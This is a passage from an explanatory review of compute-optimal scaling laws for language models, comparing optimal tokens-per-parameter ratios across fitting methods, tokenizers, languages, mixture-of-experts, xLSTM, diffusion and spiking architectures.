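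Neither exponent is very reliable, since the second fit put E at zero. The better design also has not been shown to have an advantage for larger models. In published runs from other teams, equally large samples of the two kinds predicted loss about equally well. Still, 13 of the 24 published designs that Kricheli and colleagues checked had too little spread in their ratios to pass their test. One was the 2024 MiniCPM study by Shengding Hu and colleagues, which used ratios of 10 to 60 and found an optimum with more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's. The Chinchilla experiment itself passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. IsoFLOP experiments like Meta's also vary the ratio at every budget, so they avoid the worst of this problem.

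### A law in which size and data interact

The choice of equation can matter as much as the choice of runs, as Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, point out in their survey of fitting methods. In the usual loss law, extra text reduces loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, reject that assumption. They trained about 1,000 models on a grid of sizes and text lengths and found that the benefit of more text depended on the size of the model. Their alternative, called Farseer, has the form

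L(N,D) = U(N) + V(N)/D^w(N)

U, V and w are each functions of model size with three constants, for a total of nine instead of five. A larger model changes the data penalty as well as the size penalty, so the optimal ratio need not follow a power law in compute.

Farseer predicted the loss of larger models and other held-out runs with an average error of 0.50%, against 2.68% for the ordinary loss law. The largest test model had 25.1 billion parameters. In this fit, 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for budgets of about 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPs, and the optimal ratio rises steadily at larger budgets. This rise supports the direction of Meta's result and conflicts with the nearly flat ratio from Czech and colleagues' surface fit, which assumes no interaction between N and D.

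Li, Zheng and colleagues note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 also have high ratios. This is weak support, because developers often train past the optimum on purpose, and Meta chose the ratio of its 405-billion-parameter model from its own extrapolation. Li, Zheng and colleagues also leave embeddings out of their parameter counts, but this is a smaller concern. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, subtracting parameters made the ratio fall as compute increased, so the omission is more likely to hide a rise than to create one.

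Farseer predicts loss very accurately, but a law can do that and still be wrong about the best ratio by a factor of two. In Epoch AI's refit, training at twice the best ratio raises the loss by only about 0.1%, a fifth of Farseer's average error. A direct test of the ratio would need several models of different sizes, all trained at a budget near 10^25 FLOPs. Neither Meta's experiment nor Farseer's included any models trained near that budget.

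## How tokenizer and architecture shift the ratio

Even a perfect fit would not give one ratio for every model, because the amount of text in a token varies by tokenizer. One tokenizer may split a page into 1,000 tokens and another into 700. If performance depends on how much text a model reads, the tokenizer with longer tokens should have the lower optimal ratio. Architectures also differ in how they use parameters, and in some, each token uses only a small share of them.

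### Bytes per parameter

*Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni et al., 2026) measured the tokenizer's effect by varying the compression rate, T, the average number of bytes of text per token. In plain English text, a byte is one character. T is hard to vary by itself with ordinary tokenizers, because longer tokens usually require a larger vocabulary and so a larger embedding table. Most of the study's models were therefore Byte Latent Transformers, which read raw bytes. A small encoder groups the bytes into segments, the main network runs once per segment, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes. A new segment starts wherever the difficulty of predicting the next byte exceeds a threshold, so changing the threshold changes T without changing the number of parameters.

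The team trained 988 of these models at compression rates from 1 to 12, plus 320 models with conventional tokenizers. Compute budgets ran from 5×10^18 to 2×10^21 FLOPs, and the training text was DCLM, a collection of English web pages. For each budget and compression rate, the team found the best amount of text with the parabola method, and then fitted all the results with

bytes = k·C^b·T^y

The number of tokens is bytes/T, so C ≈ 6N·bytes/T. Solving for N and dividing gives

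bytes/N ≈ 6k²·C^(2b−1)·T^(2y−1)

If y were 0.5, the optimal number of bytes per parameter would not depend on T, the number of bytes per token. If y were 1, it would rise in proportion to T, and every tokenizer would have the same optimal number of tokens per parameter. The fitted y was 0.479 for the byte-level models (95% interval 0.458 to 0.500) and 0.446 for the conventional tokenizers (0.387 to 0.506). In the byte-level fit, going from 1 byte per token to 12 lowers the optimal bytes per parameter by about 10%, whereas y = 1 would raise it twelvefold.

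A y of 0.5 means that the compute saved by compression is split equally between a larger model and more text. Doubling T halves the compute needed to process a byte, so at a fixed compute budget the product of parameters and bytes can double. The best choice is then about 41% more parameters and 41% more text. That text takes about 29% fewer tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter halves.

For English, the optimum was near 60 bytes per parameter. The table converts that into tokens per parameter for the tokenizers in the study. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the standard method, builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging common pairs of symbols. SuperBPE also allows tokens that span several words.

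| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.01 | 59 |
| BPE with 90% of the vocabulary disabled | 3.71 | 16 |
| BPE with 75% of the vocabulary disabled | 4.16 | 14 |
| BPE (Llama 3's tokenizer) | 4.57 | 13 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | just under 10 |

Limisiewicz and colleagues write that Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter holds at the compression rate of a BPE tokenizer, but their own numbers don't quite fit that. Their 60 bytes per parameter equal 20 tokens only at 3 bytes per token. At 4.57 bytes per token, they equal about 13 tokens, and 20 tokens would be 91 bytes. Including the embedding parameters, which they left out of N, widens the gap. At 10^20 FLOPs, the best BPE model has roughly a billion parameters without its embedding table and a quarter more with it, which lowers the ratio from 13 to about 10.

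That is close to the 10 to 12 that Apple's researchers found on web text, some of it from the same DCLM project. The remaining difference from Chinchilla probably has other causes, such as the data or the training settings; the team used a single learning rate and batch size for every run. The effect of compression is therefore much better established than the figure of 60.

### Other languages

The team also trained separate byte-level models on five other languages, all at 10^20 FLOPs. The table's second column gives the number of bytes needed to express the same sentences, relative to English. The last column is the best bytes per parameter divided by the best compression rate.

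| Language | Relative length in bytes | Best bytes per parameter | Best bytes per token | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 62 | 3.7 | 17 |
| French | 1.2 | 58 | 4.2 | 14 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 61 | 5.1 | 12 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 76 | 4.6 | 17 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 96 | 5.7 | 17 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 96 | 8.1 | 12 |
| English with dummy bytes | 2.0 | 91 | 7.0 | 13 |

For the control in the last row, the team padded English text with meaningless bytes to twice its length, which halved its information density. If only information mattered, the optimum should have doubled to 124 bytes per parameter. It rose only to 91, so either the extra bytes have some effect of their own or the estimates are rough. Russian, which also takes twice as many bytes as English, ended up close to the padded English. Its high figure therefore probably reflects the storage of Cyrillic at two bytes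 per letter more than the language itself.

Length in bytes doesn't fully explain the differences between languages, since Vietnamese needs 40% more bytes than English but has about the same optimum. In models trained on all six languages together, the differences mostly disappeared, and every language had an optimum between 69 and 78 bytes per parameter.

### Llama 3's tokenizer and vocabulary size

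Llama 3's tokenizer can't explain Meta's extrapolated optimum of 41 tokens per parameter, because it should have lowered the ratio. Meta measured 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English text, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's tokenizer. If the optimal number of bytes per parameter stays constant, that change lowers the optimal ratio by a fifth. At 4.57 bytes per token, 41 tokens per parameter is 187 bytes per parameter, three times the optimum in the tokenizer study.

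Within the range that Meta tested, the two studies agree fairly well. At 10^20 FLOPs, Meta's fitted line gives about 15 tokens per parameter, and the 60-byte rule gives 13. They disagree only when Meta's line is extended to much larger budgets. In the tokenizer study, bytes per parameter stayed flat for conventional tokenizers as compute grew, but fell by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute for the byte-level models.

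A larger vocabulary adds embedding parameters and usually makes tokens longer, and both effects lower the ratio. Chaofan Tao and colleagues argued in 2024 that larger models should have larger vocabularies. If so, the optimal number of tokens per parameter should fall as compute budgets grow, because the tokens get longer.

Limisiewicz and colleagues found the opposite trend in their byte-level models, where the best compression rate fell from 3.69 bytes per token at 10^20 FLOPs to 3.33 at 2×10^21. At 60 bytes per parameter, this drop raises the ratio from 16 to 18 tokens per parameter. At their largest budget, disabling 90% of the BPE vocabulary gave a slightly lower loss than keeping all of it (0.8466 against 0.8479 bits per byte).

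The tokenizer study attributes its disagreement with Tao's team partly to embedding tables. Tao's team changed compression by changing the vocabulary, so a large table took up much of a small model's parameter count. In the tokenizer study's own models, the BPE table made up 77% of the smallest model's parameters and 7% of the largest's. A large vocabulary therefore looks wasteful in small models and becomes practical in large ones, whether or not longer tokens help.

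The evaluations also differed in how they limited context. Tao's team gave each model the same number of tokens, so a tokenizer with longer tokens gave its model more text to predict from. Limisiewicz and colleagues fixed the number of bytes instead, which seems fairer, though this account of the dispute comes from one side.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense transformer, the parameter count N determines both how much memory the model needs and how much compute it uses per token. A mixture-of-experts model separates the two. It replaces feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, with sets of alternative layers called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few experts in each set. Training compute therefore depends on the active parameters, those a given token uses, while memory depends on the total.

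The ratio can change severalfold depending on whether we count active or total parameters. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large has 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active, and Tencent trained it on 7 trillion tokens. That is 135 tokens per active parameter or 18 per total parameter.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained more than 280 dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same filtered web text. They used the same recipe for all of them, except that they lowered the learning rate as the number of experts grew. Each token used one expert. They fitted a version of the loss law in which the constants and exponents depend on the number of experts. The table gives the optimal number of tokens per active parameter, calculated from the paper's optimal model sizes and token counts.

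| Experts | 10^20 FLOPs | 10^21 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 17 | 12 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 26 | 16 | 9.6 |
| 32 | 37 | 20 | 11 |

This direction makes sense because extra experts add capacity with almost no extra compute. A model with few active parameters is therefore less limited by its size, and more of the compute budget can go to training on more text. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models, reports the same result from another comparison with dense models. At any given compute budget, the best mixture-of-experts model used less compute per token and more data than the best dense model.

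Counting total parameters reverses the trend. Feed-forward layers make up about two thirds of each block in Ludziejewski and colleagues' design, so using 32 experts multiplies the total parameter count by roughly 20. At 10^20 FLOPs, the optimum is about 2 tokens per total parameter with 32 experts, compared with 5.7 for the dense model.

It is less clear how long the gap lasts as budgets grow. In the table, 32 experts raise the ratio 6.5-fold at 10^20 FLOPs but only 2.4-fold at 10^22. This narrowing is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiment had 2.7 billion active parameters and every optimum in the last two columns is larger than that. The narrowing also depends on exponents that change with the number of experts. If only the constants A and B changed, the gap would be the same at every budget. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026)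 analyses theoretically when adding experts mainly changes the constants.

Tencent's own fit put the optimum much higher. *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) reports that the team trained mixture-of-experts models with 10 million to 1 billion active parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and applied the parabola method. Extrapolated to the final model's budget, the fit gave 58.1 billion active parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens, or 96 tokens per active parameter. Tencent then chose a somewhat smaller model and more text, reasoning that loss changes little near the optimum.

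The same formulas give a ratio of about 130 at 10^20 FLOPs, which is within the tested range, so the long extrapolation isn't what made the ratio high. Because the team fitted no dense models, there is no way to tell how much of the ratio of 96 comes from the experts and how much from Tencent's data, settings and unusual compute formula, which counts about 9.6 FLOPs per active parameter per token instead of 6.

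All these optima minimise loss. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) looked at test performance instead in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. With the layer width and the number of experts per token fixed, adding experts lowered the number of tokens per total parameter without changing the training compute.

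Adding experts kept lowering training loss and errors on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. On school mathematics problems, adding experts improved results only up to a point and then made them worse. Mathematics performance peaked near 20 tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Neither reinforcement learning after training nor extra computation at test time removed the difference between mathematics and the other tasks.

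The match with Chinchilla's 20 is probably a coincidence, since Nakamura and colleagues held the text fixed, counted inactive parameters and measured mathematical reasoning instead of loss. They also trained no standard dense transformers for comparison. Their result does resemble the finding by Roberts and colleagues that knowledge tasks benefit more from extra parameters and code tasks more from extra data.

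### xLSTM

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) make the cleanest comparison between architectures in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. They trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 dense transformers on the same data with the same recipe. An xLSTM replaces attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token, so its compute grows linearly with text length, while the compute for attention grows with the square of the length. They calculated compute exactly instead of using C ≈ 6ND, which leaves out attention.

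| Parameters | Transformer | xLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 29 | 20 |
| 1 billion | 23 | 16 |
| 8 billion | 13 | 10 |
| 67 billion | 7.6 | 6.0 |

At equal size, the transformer's optimal tokens-per-parameter ratio is about 30% to 40% higher than the xLSTM's, up to 8 billion parameters. At an equal budget of 10^20 FLOPs, the fitted formulas give about 24 tokens per parameter for the transformer and 16 for the xLSTM. The two train on nearly the same number of tokens, but the xLSTM can have more parameters because its memory updates take less compute than attention.

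The decline in the ratio with model size is less trustworthy than the gap between architectures. The transformers' exponent a was 0.575, almost exactly what Porian and colleagues got before they tuned the training settings for each model size. That tuning nearly removed the decline. Beck and colleagues note this and say that full tuning would have taken too much compute at their scale. The values for 8 and 67 billion parameters are also extrapolated well beyond the sizes of the models used in the fit.

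Context length, the amount of text a model processes at once, made little difference. For a transformer with 1 billion parameters, the optimal ratio was 24.6 tokens per parameter at a context of 2,048 tokens and 22.5 at both 8,192 and 16,384. With longer contexts, attention uses more of a fixed compute budget, so the optimal model size and the optimal amount of training text both shrink, and their ratio stays about the same.

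### Diffusion and spiking models

A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a text, instead of predicting the next one. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained such models at nine budgets from 3×10^18 to 10^21 FLOPs in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*. For the 1.1×10^23 FLOPs used to train LLaDA, an existing diffusion model, their parabola fit gives an optimum of 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, a ratio of 80. Their surface fit gives a ratio of roughly 100. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens.

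Ni and colleagues conclude that diffusion models need two to five times as much data as next-token transformers at the same compute. They suggest that a model needs more text to take in the same information when part of each text is hidden. This explanation is plausible, but they compared their fit only with Chinchilla's published coefficients and trained no next-token transformers under their own recipe.

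Training recipes can make a difference that large even when the architecture stays the same. At 10^20 FLOPs, Ludziejewski and colleagues found an optimum of 5.7 tokens per parameter for dense transformers, while Beck and colleagues found about 24, although both teams used filtered web text and tokenizers with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. The ratio of 80 is still well above both figures, so diffusion probably does raise the optimum, but by an uncertain amount.

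In spiking models, whose artificial neurons pass on only ones and zeros to save energy, the optimal ratio again depends heavily on which parameters are counted. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, fitted parabolas at four small compute budgets, from 3×10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. With all parameters counted, the optimal ratio fell from 4.9 to 3.5 tokens per parameter over that range. Without the two vocabulary tables, which held 15% to 67% of the parameters, it fell from 25 to 4.7 in the same runs. The team also trained dense transformers the same way but published only their losses, so the effect of spiking on the ratio remains unknown.
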